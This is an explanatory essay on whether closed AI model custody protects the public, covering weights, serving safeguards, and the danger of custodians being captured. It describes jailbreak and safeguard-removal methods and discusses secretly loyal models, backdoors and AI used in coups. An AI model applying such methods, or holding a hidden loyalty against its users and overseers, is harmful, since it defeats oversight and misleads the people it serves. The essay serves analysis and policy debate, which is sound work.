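# Closed AI models and the risk that their custodian is the threat: do monitoring and withdrawal still protect?

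## How AI models are held and served

AI models reach the public in two main ways. The developer of an open model publishes the trained model as files that anyone may download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the model's files on its own machines or those of a hosting company it has chosen, and other people can use the model only by sending requests to an online service. The strongest models tend to be closed, but estimates cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) put the best open models only six to twelve months behind.

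People in AI policy still disagree about whether powerful models should stay closed. Supporters argue that the holder of a closed model can keep monitoring how people use it, correct it, limit its use and switch it off, and that nobody can do this once a model is on other people's computers. Critics reply that the holder of these powers may turn out to be the threat. Judging between these arguments requires knowing what the holder of a model has in its possession, and what happens between a user's question and the model's answer.

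### Weights, and what it takes to run them

The main thing a developer publishes or withholds is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, and they determine how it turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University treats the availability of the weights as the key to whether a model counts as open, though developers also differ in how much of their code and training data they reveal. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer. They can also change its behaviour by fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights by continuing the training on new examples. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than the original training.

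Open weights are weights that a developer has published for anyone to download. Under closed custody, the weights stay on machines that the developer or its chosen hosts control, and everyone else uses the model through a service. The custodian is the body that holds the weights and decides who may use the model and how.

Running a large model requires expensive hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware needed in early 2025 to run Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion weights. At the model's original precision of two bytes per weight, the weights fill 810 gigabytes of memory. One Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, had 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000. Loading the model took eleven chips, and a twelfth made room for the extra 123 gigabytes of working memory that a conversation of the maximum length requires. The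 twelve chips cost about $300,000, not including servers and electricity. Rounding each weight to a single byte halves the memory they fill, so eight chips are enough, at about $200,000.

Most individuals couldn't afford sums like these, but a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could, and anyone who can't buy the chips can rent them by the hour from a cloud company. Small models need less hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek also published smaller versions of its R1 model, and Solaiman and colleagues note that one with eight billion weights runs on a personal computer.

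Users of a closed model need no chips of their own and pay for access instead. When Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it charged $10 per million tokens sent to the model and $50 per million tokens the model produced. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.) But each request passes through machines controlled by someone else, who can subject it to checks.

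### One request to a closed model

Suppose someone asks Fable 5 to find a security flaw in banking software. The sender may be a programmer at the bank or a thief. Either is an outside user, a person who reaches the model only through the service and has no say over the custodian.

Users need an account, and for a few uses the company also requires proof of identity. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside firm, Persona, collects and keeps the documents. Anthropic can later ban the account for breaking its rules, and a user who thinks the ban is a mistake can appeal to Anthropic.

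The service then counts each customer's requests and tokens, tops up the allowance continuously, and rejects anything above it with an error message. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a customer on the lowest standard tier may send up to 4,000 requests a minute to Fable 5 and spend up to $500 a month. New customers may start with lower limits, and the largest negotiate their own, with no monthly cap. Anthropic says it sets the limits to reduce misuse and because capacity is scarce. Limits this high mainly restrict people who need the model in bulk, and they will not stop someone from asking a single dangerous question.

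The service next checks the request itself using classifiers, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as smaller AI systems that look for potentially harmful requests and outputs during the conversation. Fable 5's classifiers cover cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on its answers. When one fires, the service passes the request to a weaker model and tells the user. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so the bank's programmer may well get the weaker model's answer to an honest question. By the company's early figures, though, fewer than 5% of sessions set off a classifier.

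If the request gets through, the model computes a reply. The developer has trained the model to decline dangerous requests, and this safeguard is part of the weights. The account check, the tally and the classifiers are separate programs, so someone who takes the weights elsewhere can run the model without them.

Classifiers also examine the reply, since an innocent-looking question can produce a harmful answer. These checks are strong but imperfect. Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

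Finally, the service stores the request and the reply. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the policy for its most capable models, including the newer Fable 5.2, sets a default retention period of at least 30 days, during which automated systems search the stored text for signs of misuse. OpenAI also keeps logs for up to 30 days by default, and both companies exempt some customers. The service keeps these logs because some attacks can't be detected from any one request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. A few hundred short prompts fit easily within a minute's allowance, so the rate limit may not catch them, but a system that can read them all together has a much better chance of doing so.

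### The same request on a downloaded copy

If the same person downloads an open model and runs it on bought or rented chips, there is no account to open, nobody counts the requests, and only the hardware limits the speed. The developer may publish input and output filters with the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that a user can trivially disable them. There is no log unless the user keeps one. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers of open models can neither watch for patterns of abuse nor trace a particular misuse to its source.

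The remaining safeguard is the training inside the weights. Removing it takes some work, but many people have already done so. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards. Researchers are trying to make this harder, for example by filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns what a user might later try to unlock. In some experiments, filtering greatly reduced what a model knew about topics relevant to biological weapons, but it was ineffective when another team tried it with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, and that developers can only hope to make the job burdensome.

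The main remaining barrier to misuse is therefore the money and expertise needed to run and fine-tune the largest open models. This barrier hinders some groups more than others, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* attributes the danger from these models mostly to well-resourced groups. People can also use an open model through a hosting company, which may require an account and keep logs just as Anthropic does, but a user who dislikes the host's checks can take the same weights elsewhere.

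Nobody can take back openly released weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a defining feature of open release. When Casper and colleagues wrote, users were downloading the larger version of gpt-oss more than three million times a month. If OpenAI stopped offering it, those copies would be unaffected.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access from fully closed to fully open. One is staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step. She notes that a developer may also restrict a service or a download to people it has vetted. Such restrictions can fail. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked twelve days after its developor began offering it as a hosted service. The important boundary for custody is the point at which the weights become public. Zhang (2026), in *Toward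 a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, explains that before this point the developer can still monitor use, update the safety filters, revoke a user's access or shut the whole system down. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this. The powers of custody are the abilities to monitor, update, limit and withdraw a model after release.

### Who the custodian is

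In the simplest case, the custodian is the developer, which writes the rules and decides who has to follow them. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, but Anthropic has turned off some of the separate programs that act as safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to approved partners, at first a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. If the bank's programmer worked for one of these partners, the request that set off a classifier on Fable 5 could go through.

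A cloud company can be a custodian too. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to other developers' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, the models run inside AWS, in accounts that their developers cannot enter. AWS also does much of the monitoring on Bedrock. For Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS stores customers' requests and the models' replies for up to 30 days, that its staff may review the ones that classifiers flag, and that it does not share this material with the developer. AWS can also suspend a customer.

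The two companies also sell the same models under a different arrangement, Claude Platform on AWS, in which Anthropic handles both the stored data and the rate limits. Some large customers will soon be able to keep the logs in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic runs the automated detection, under a scheme described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The powers of custody can therefore be divided between parties and reassigned by contract.

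A state can exercise some of a custodian's powers over a model without holding its weights. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, wherever they were. The order covered even Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, including those who reached the models through AWS, Google and Microsoft. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day.

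Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The Act lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never used one so broadly. Anthropic publicly objected to the decision and complied the same evening.

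Accounts, rate limits, classifiers and logs act on whoever sends a request, such as the person with the banking software, and not on the developer, host or state. The custodian installs these checks, sets their thresholds and can lift them for any customer it chooses. Critics of closed custody warn of capture, in which the custodian's powers come to serve a few people against the public. Those people would not have to get past the checks, because they would be running them. This leaves open what the checks can do about whoever runs the service.

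## The argument that closed models are safer

The argument for keeping powerful models closed moves from what a custodian can do to what will happen to the public. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Some of a model's dangerous abilities come to light only after its release.
2. A custodian that holds the weights can respond, because it can monitor use, update the model, limit its use and withdraw it.
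3. The weights sit in a few places, which the custodian can guard.
4. A developer that publishes the weights gives all this up for good.
5. The custodian will use its powers to prevent harm.

The conclusion is that the public is safer if powerful models stay closed.

The conclusion depends on the fifth premise, which advocates seldom write down, though they defend the first four at length. Suppose a company learns, a month after launch, that its closed model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. It can see from its logs who is asking, its servers are secure, and an engineer could block the requests that afternoon. The company does nothing, because a block would annoy customers who bring in much of its revenue. The first four premises are true in this story, but they don't protect the public, because they establish only that the custodian can prevent harm.

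### Where the argument comes from

An early form of the argument concerned technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

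Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people in any large population would use it, and no government could confiscate all the materials. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. A dangerous technology is much easier to control when it depends on something scarce. Bostrom suggests creating similar scarcity in biology. A small number of closely monitored providers could sell DNA synthesis as a service, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine that makes DNA. Closed custody is the same arrangement with an AI model in place of the machine.

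Bostrom does not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball. The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubted that small groups are becoming more able to damage the world, since he had seen no data series showing such a trend. He also warned against making policy from extreme cases. These are fair objections to worldwide surveillance, which Bostrom discusses at length, but the argument for closed models requires only the weaker assumption that some models have abilities that are dangerous in some people's hands.

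Bostrom acknowledges that he passes over most of the downsides of stronger policing and global governance because they are well known. He does warn that a world government would be a single point of failure if a harmful ideology or interest group captured it. That warning is about governments, not companies that sell DNA.

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) applies the idea to AI. A trained model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. Developers who hand over the information cannot separate good uses from bad ones. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive text. The researchers published the model but withheld the last piece of code it needed to produce text. People could not use the chatbot without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction.

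Under structured access, the developer keeps the information and offers the tool through a service. The developer therefore keeps a custodian's powers, including the power to withdraw the tool. Shevlane considers that power important because a technology's effects are hard to forecast before release.

He also answers the objection that structured access centralises power in developers. He argues that governments or independent bodies could set the rules on access, and that publishing a model would not necessarily spread power. Even if handcuffs were widely available, he points out, the police would still be the ones making arrests, because the law permits them to. He adds that a developer could refuse to serve governments that want AI for political repression. This assumes that the developer wants to refuse and that the government cannot force it to comply.

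Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, put more weight on the late discovery of a model's abilities. They observe that abilities have often emerged unexpectedly, and that people have found some only after deployment. If this happens with an open model, there is no "undo" function. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and a criminal who profits from the ability has good reason not to. Downloaders can also add abilities by fine-tuning, so tests of the original model may miss what later versions can do. Seger and colleagues conclude that developers should not publish some highly capable models, "at least initially".

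They treat concentrated power as a separate problem with its own remedies. These include citizens' assemblies, oversight boards whose members are drawn from the public by lot, and a "golden share" that can outvote all other shares, held by a trust governed by a representative sample of the public. These measures would make a custodian more likely to use its powers well, but the advice to keep dangerous models closed does not depend on their being adopted.

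*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers of access. Anyone could download small models meant for teaching. Research models would require registration and other checks, which would become stricter for more capable models. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, through a service that records what they do. According to the paper, a host has the four powers of custody and can also detect unusual activity and investigate abuse, none of which a publisher can do. The paper also explains that passing a safety test means less for an open model, because the test covers one version and downloaders can make any number of others. In one experiment it cites, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B using less than $200 of computing.

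Toh and Jain also state their position mathematically, and the formula makes the missing premise easy to see. Let X be the breadth of access to a model, from 0 (nobody has access) to 1 (anyone may download it). The expected risk, R, depends on the model's capability C, its autonomy A, the stakes D in the field where people use it, and the strength of control K. A regulator decides how much risk is tolerable, Rmax. The widest permissible access is then the largest X for which

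R(C, A, D, K(X, S)) ≤ Rmax

where S reflects the model's intended use and how safe it has proved to be. Control weakens as access widens, and at X = 1 none is left. But K depends only on X and S. If an honest regulator and a would-be dictator each gave the same model to the same share of the public, the formula would assign them the same strength of control. Toh and Jain do acknowledge that restricting access concentrates capability in fewer hands, and they want public bodies to run the tiers instead of developers. Neither point enters the calculation of risk.

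### The value of waiting

Advocates also argue for keeping a model closed even when they think it is probably harmless, because publication is irreversible. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. Staying closed therefore has option value, since it keeps the choice open until the developer knows more.

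Suppose that publishing a model would bring benefits worth 100 if it is harmless and do damage worth 1,000 if it has a hidden dangerous ability. The developer puts the chance of danger at 5%. Publishing today has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, compared with 0 for never publishing. Now suppose that a year of closed use would reveal whether the model is dangerous, that the custodian could prevent any damage during that year, and that the delay would reduce the benefits by a fifth. Waiting a year and then publishing only if the model is harmless has an expected value of 0.95 × 80 = 76.

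Waiting is better here even though the developer is 95% sure that the model is harmless. The result depends on how much of the benefits the delay forfeits and how much the developer learns. If waiting forfeited more than about 53% of the benefits, publishing at once would be better. If the developer learned nothing during the year and published anyway, waiting would be worth only 0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 26.

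The option to open a model later is also worth little to the public if its holder never intends to use it. A company that sells access to a closed model has a commercial reason to keep it closed even after the danger has passed. Some developers do open their models after a delay. The framework describes how Z.AI, a Chinese company that helped write it, released its model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then the company widened access, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Seger and colleagues expect that some models will become safe to publish as society's defences improve.

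### The exchange of July 2026

In July 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, prompted AI companies to argue publicly over these questions. The Trump administration considered measures including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The US accused these laboratories of stealing American research through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

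On 24 July Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging the government not to restrict open models. It had 77 signatories early on, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and later more than 230. The signatories accept much of the premise that publication is final, because released weights are beyond the developer's control and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they deny that this makes relying on closed models safer. They argue that attackers can breach or misuse closed models, that these models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that depending on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They also argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that open weights let many teams find and fix flaws.

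Google and OpenAI, which compete with Anthropic to sell closed models, did not sign at first but did so over the weekend. Anthropic did not sign. Critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to defend its business.

On 27 July Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would protect companies like his from competition but do nothing about misuse, because the people likely to misuse a model are seldom legitimate American businesses. But he said open models may carry a higher risk, because it is very difficult to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. He asked for tighter controls on selling chips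 and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Amodei agreed with the signatories that open models widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, but he disagreed that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He feared that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to deploy even in the best case.

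Tests before release would catch some dangerous abilities, but not those that nobody has thought to look for. If the tests were perfect, a developer could safely publish any model that passed, and the custodian's powers to monitor and withdraw it would add little. If some dangers come to light only after release, developers have reason to want both the tests and those powers.

The signatories describe closed providers as fragile and too few, but do not discuss what would happen if a provider turned its powers against the public. Amodei comes closer to this problem, because he mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI. He writes that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and its security ministry. Such a model would be completely closed. Its custodian could monitor, update, limit and withdraw it, but these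 powers would not protect the people under surveillance.

### How the argument fares against outside users

Even if we assume for now that the custodian is honest and competent and that the only threat comes from outside users, the premises about late discovery, the four powers, guarding and irreversibility still face objections.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, accept that publication is irreversible but ask how much danger it adds. They call this marginal risk, meaning the extra risk from an open model compared with closed models or with existing tools such as web search. A model that repeats information about a pathogen already on Wikipedia adds very little. To estimate marginal risk, an analyst should identify the threat and the likely attackers, establish what risk and defences exist without open models, look for evidence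 of added risk, ask how easily defences could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six.

They then worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find the flaws first. A custodian's monitoring might not help much, because honest security staff make the same requests as attackers. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and can often run it on a laptop, whereas the developer of a closed model can enforce rules against such images.

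The judgement about software flaws applies to the models of early 2024. By June 2026 Anthropic was running classifiers on Fable 5 to block help with cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not cover "unknown unknowns", and a danger discovered only after release may well be one of these. If people judge each open model only against the previous one, every release may look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore advises developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

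Some supporters of open models would restrict them in extreme cases. Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, writes in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that the strongest argument for restriction is that a release cannot be undone. He would let a government block a release if there were clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open model that dangerous, but he thought one would eventually appear. The marginal-risk objection therefore limits the argument for closed custody to models that offer dangerous help people cannot easily get elsewhere.

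A rival can also copy much of what a closed model can do without stealing its weights, by sending the service a great many questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation. The custodian has no control over the resulting model, and if the rival publishes the weights, nobody can control it. Amodei writes that distillation takes far less computing than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. He adds that many of the companies that use distillation release open models.

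The custodian can use its own powers against distillation, since copying on this scale requires many queries. Shevlane suggested quotas for this purpose, and Fable 5's classifiers screen for attempts to train a rival model on its answers. But large honest customers also send many queries, so a limit strict enough to stop every copier would hurt them too. Distillation also has ordinary uses in improving and evaluating models. Amodei and the July letter's signatories both favour targeted legal and commercial measures against the abuses. These measures may slow copying but are unlikely to end it.

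Even without copying, other developers may publish models that are nearly as capable. The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026) argues against Amodei's proposals that someone whom Anthropic's safeguards turn away can download a comparable open model instead. Open models can also help people attack closed ones. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers used the weights of two open models to generate strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

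One reply is that closed models will be so far ahead that their owners can deal with whatever people do with open ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, gave this answer in an exchange quoted in the post, though he said he was not confident. He expected advanced AI with access to government intelligence data to discover most terrorist groups that tried to build a biological weapon. The post's author doubts that any country could set up surveillance on this scale in time. Even if one could, the public would depend even more on whoever controlled the closed models behaving well.

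A more modest reply is that restricting access is useful even if it only delays the spread of dangerous abilities. Toh and Jain expect some weights to leak and some developers to publish regardless, and claim only that restricted access would make the spread of the most capable models slower and more expensive. If the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, an honest custodian can use those months to learn what its model can do and warn the people at risk, who can then repair their software or tighten checks on DNA orders. During those months, however, the custodian and anyone who can command it have abilities that the rest of the public lacks.

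## What it means for the custodian to be the threat

Capture occurs when a custodian's powers come to serve a few people against the public. It can happen without the model malfunctioning or anyone breaking in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that AI can shift power between people while behaving just as its operators intend. The paper also says that concentrated power is not a catastrophe in itself. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. For capture, they have to explain who could have stopped it and why they did not.

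Captures differ greatly in scale. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reserves the word "extreme" for cases in which AI lets a few people severely disempower the majority and make their own position impossible to contest or reverse. A company whose founder makes its chatbot praise one politician meets the definition of capture but falls far short of being extreme in this sense.

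### Four forms of capture

In the simplest case, the threat comes only from the people already in charge. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to use AI to seize a country. Leaders can also use a model for much smaller ends. In the AXRP podcast episode *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says Elon Musk altered the standing instructions of his company's chatbot, Grok, to promote political views Musk likes. Nobody has to evade a safeguard to do this, because writing those instructions is part of the company's job.

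An insider acting alone, such as an engineer who secretly alters a model during training, has access but no such authority. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) estimates that about 25 people, mostly senior officials and company executives, are high-priority suspects for wanting a leading model to secretly serve them. Adding every technical insider with access to the training systems raises the number to between 500 and 2,000. When an insider acts alone, the company's leaders are among the victims, and they will want to use their own security controls and logs to catch the culprit.

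A state can compel the custodian or take it over. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), raises the possibility of governments expropriating data centres on their territory and using the AI inside them. A government order may be enough to compel the company, as it was when Anthropic cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. No public evidence shows that this order served a small group at the public's expense, but an official with private aims could issue one in the same way. A foreign state could also recruit or plant staff inside the company, which would combine state capture with capture by an insider.

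A custodian can become a threat gradually, under commercial or political pressure, without anyone planning it. A company might relax a rule for its largest customer, then soften a report that would embarrass a minister, and new staff would take both decisions as normal practice. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how its models should behave, that Claude is central to its commercial success, which is in turn "central to our mission". Such a belief can be sincere and still give a company a principled-sounding reason never to lose a big customer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Hadshar describes a national version of the same drift, in which elections continue and voters grow richer while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and decide where the money goes. Because the capture is gradual, people who might have objected may never find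 a clear moment to do so.

### Where capture shades into other things

In regulatory capture, an industry gains influence over the public body that is meant to control it. For example, the leading AI company might persuade the government, on grounds of national security, to restrict its competitors. Davidson and colleagues mention such lobbying as one way for a leader to prolong its lead. The company would have influenced its regulator with money and argument, as any large firm can, and its model might serve the public just as before. The harder case is a company that has its best model plan the campaign while its service refuses to help the campaign's opponents. That company is using its control over access for political advantage, so it has turned its custodianship against the public as well as capturing the regulator.

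Ordinary market power lets a company charge high prices or turn customers away. Davidson and colleagues describe an extreme case, which they leave out of their analysis of coups, in which an AI company keeps a monopoly, earns trillions of dollars and outgrows the rest of the economy until it has lawfully bought most of the country's resources and effectively become the government. Whether this is capture depends on whether the public can still push back. A company that the legislature can still tax or break up has market power, however great. But if the company threatens to switch off services that hospitals and courts rely on unless the legislature backs down, it is using its power as custodian against the public, and the fact that it bought its resources lawfully doesn't rule out capture.

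A negligent custodian fails to use its powers properly, but not to benefit anyone. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) reports that a widely used frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. An executive might have ordered this, or it might have been an accident of training that nobody noticed. Users would see the same answers either way. Evidence of intent would distinguish the two cases, and the company's response once it knew might too. A company that keeps the behaviour because its owner likes it, or leaves a known danger in place to protect its revenue, can no longer plead negligence and is already far into slow bending.

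### The people who could refuse

Even a dictator depends on other people to fight, keep records and collect taxes, and those people sometimes refuse. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, an episode known as the Saturday Night Massacre. Davidson and colleagues cite it alongside soldiers who refused to join coups and employees who exposed their companies.

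Refusal matters partly because a coup's success depends on whether soldiers expect it to succeed. In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to argue that soldiers want to be on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to convince the army that they have already won. A tenth of the army may be enough if it holds the radio stations and nobody speaks up. By the same logic, a few early and visible refusals can make the coup fail. People can also refuse after a coup has succeeded. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana in which discontent was so widespread that the military rulers handed power back to a more democratic government.

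Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove these people from the process, and they identify three ways in which this might happen.

One way is to replace people who might refuse with AI systems that openly obey a single leader, which the report calls singular loyalty. In one of its scenarios, a head of state facing a tense rivalry abroad insists that robot soldiers obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the leader, but nobody decides which takes priority if the two conflict. In another, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any lawful instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, and managers reply that these would hurt productivity. Neither scenario requires anyone to be planning a coup. The leader has real authority and faces real competition, but AI systems that won't refuse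 have replaced the people who would have.

The number of AI workers that could replace human staff is very large. The report uses a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems used computing as efficiently as brains do, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies at once, a wide range because the brain's figure is so uncertain. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 1,800 for the average American worker. Even a million copies would let a leader do without most of the staff of a company or ministry.

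A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately trained into a model, to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users or institution. It differs from a simple backdoor, which produces a few fixed misbehaviours in response to rare inputs. A secretly loyal model would adapt its methods and choose when to act, as a human spy does. Models with singular loyalty replace people who might refuse an order, but a secret loyalty leaves those people in their posts, unaware that there is anything to refuse. A general who would never knowingly buy robots that answer to a company's chief executive would buy secretly loyal ones if they had passed every test of obedience to the law.

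The third way is exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. Other people could normally use equally good AI to expose a plot or defend against it, but not if the best systems belong to one company, or to a few people inside it. Once AI can do AI research, the leaders may also no longer need the researchers who would have noticed the plot. The three dangers reinforce one another, since a leader with exclusive access could get expert help in obtaining AI systems that are openly or secretly loyal to them.

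Closed custody helps create this exclusive access. Under the argument for closed models, a model that is very good at hacking should be kept from almost everyone, and the better the custodian does this, the fewer outsiders can match the custodian's abilities. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to withhold such abilities from the public for safety reasons, while chief executives could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access. Keeping a model closed to protect the public from outside users can therefore leave the public less protected from the custodian.

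Some developers hope that the model itself will refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how much models help users who seek to shift power, notes that Anthropic's policies forbid assisting illegitimate concentrations of power and that OpenAI's forbid eroding civic participation. Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It tells Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", a passage that *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* singles out.

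A model's refusal could stop an insider or a customer who cannot retrain it. It is a weaker check on the company, which can train the refusal out. A writer for Lawfare, a site about law and national security, points out that a real constitution limits the ruler's power to protect the ruled, and that Anthropic's constitution for Claude does not set out to do this. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a post on the blog TheZvi, argues that it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, because so much of it will need to change. That is sensible advice about a second draft, but it leaves the company free to change the values that are supposed to make the model resist it, and the company can do this more easily than an army can change a soldier's conscience.

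### Who is likeliest to abuse the power

In January 2026, Amodei ranked the possible abusers of AI based on their access to it, existing political power and history of repression. He put the Chinese Communist Party first because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies that are competitive in AI came second. They have laws and customs against turning the army and the intelligence services on their own citizens, but a government might get round these safeguards because AI tools need so few operators. Non-democratic countries with large data centres came third, and AI companies fourth.

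Amodei placed companies below states because companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, though they have the data centres, the models, the expertise and daily contact with up to hundreds of millions of users. Much of what an AI-run autocracy requires would be illegal, or at least very suspicious, for a company to build. He still thought that a company could use its products to manipulate its users on a huge scale. Amodei runs one of the companies he was ranking, so readers may want to discount the low placing, though he could have left companies off the list. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he recalled that the East India Company took on some of the functions of a state, and he doubted that the most capable AI could safely be entrusted wholly to either governments or companies.

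The ranking lists states and companies as separate actors, but a state can act through a company. If a democratic government is more dangerous than an AI company and can give that company orders, then the company's place at the bottom of the list is little reassurance, because the government could take the company's closed model.

Davidson compares the two routes in the AXRP interview. A company already has exclusive access to its own models, but it would have to hide their loyalty from the army, its customers and most of its own staff, possibly for years. A president can openly demand loyal systems and defend the demand as lawful, but first has to get hold of the technology. Hadshar reports in a forum post, *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, that some specialists who worry about deliberate seizures of power mainly fear the head of an AI company, while others mainly fear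 a head of state. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He illustrated it with two uncertain steps at 40% each, which multiply to 16%, then wondered whether the total should be higher because there are two routes.

### Grounds for doubt

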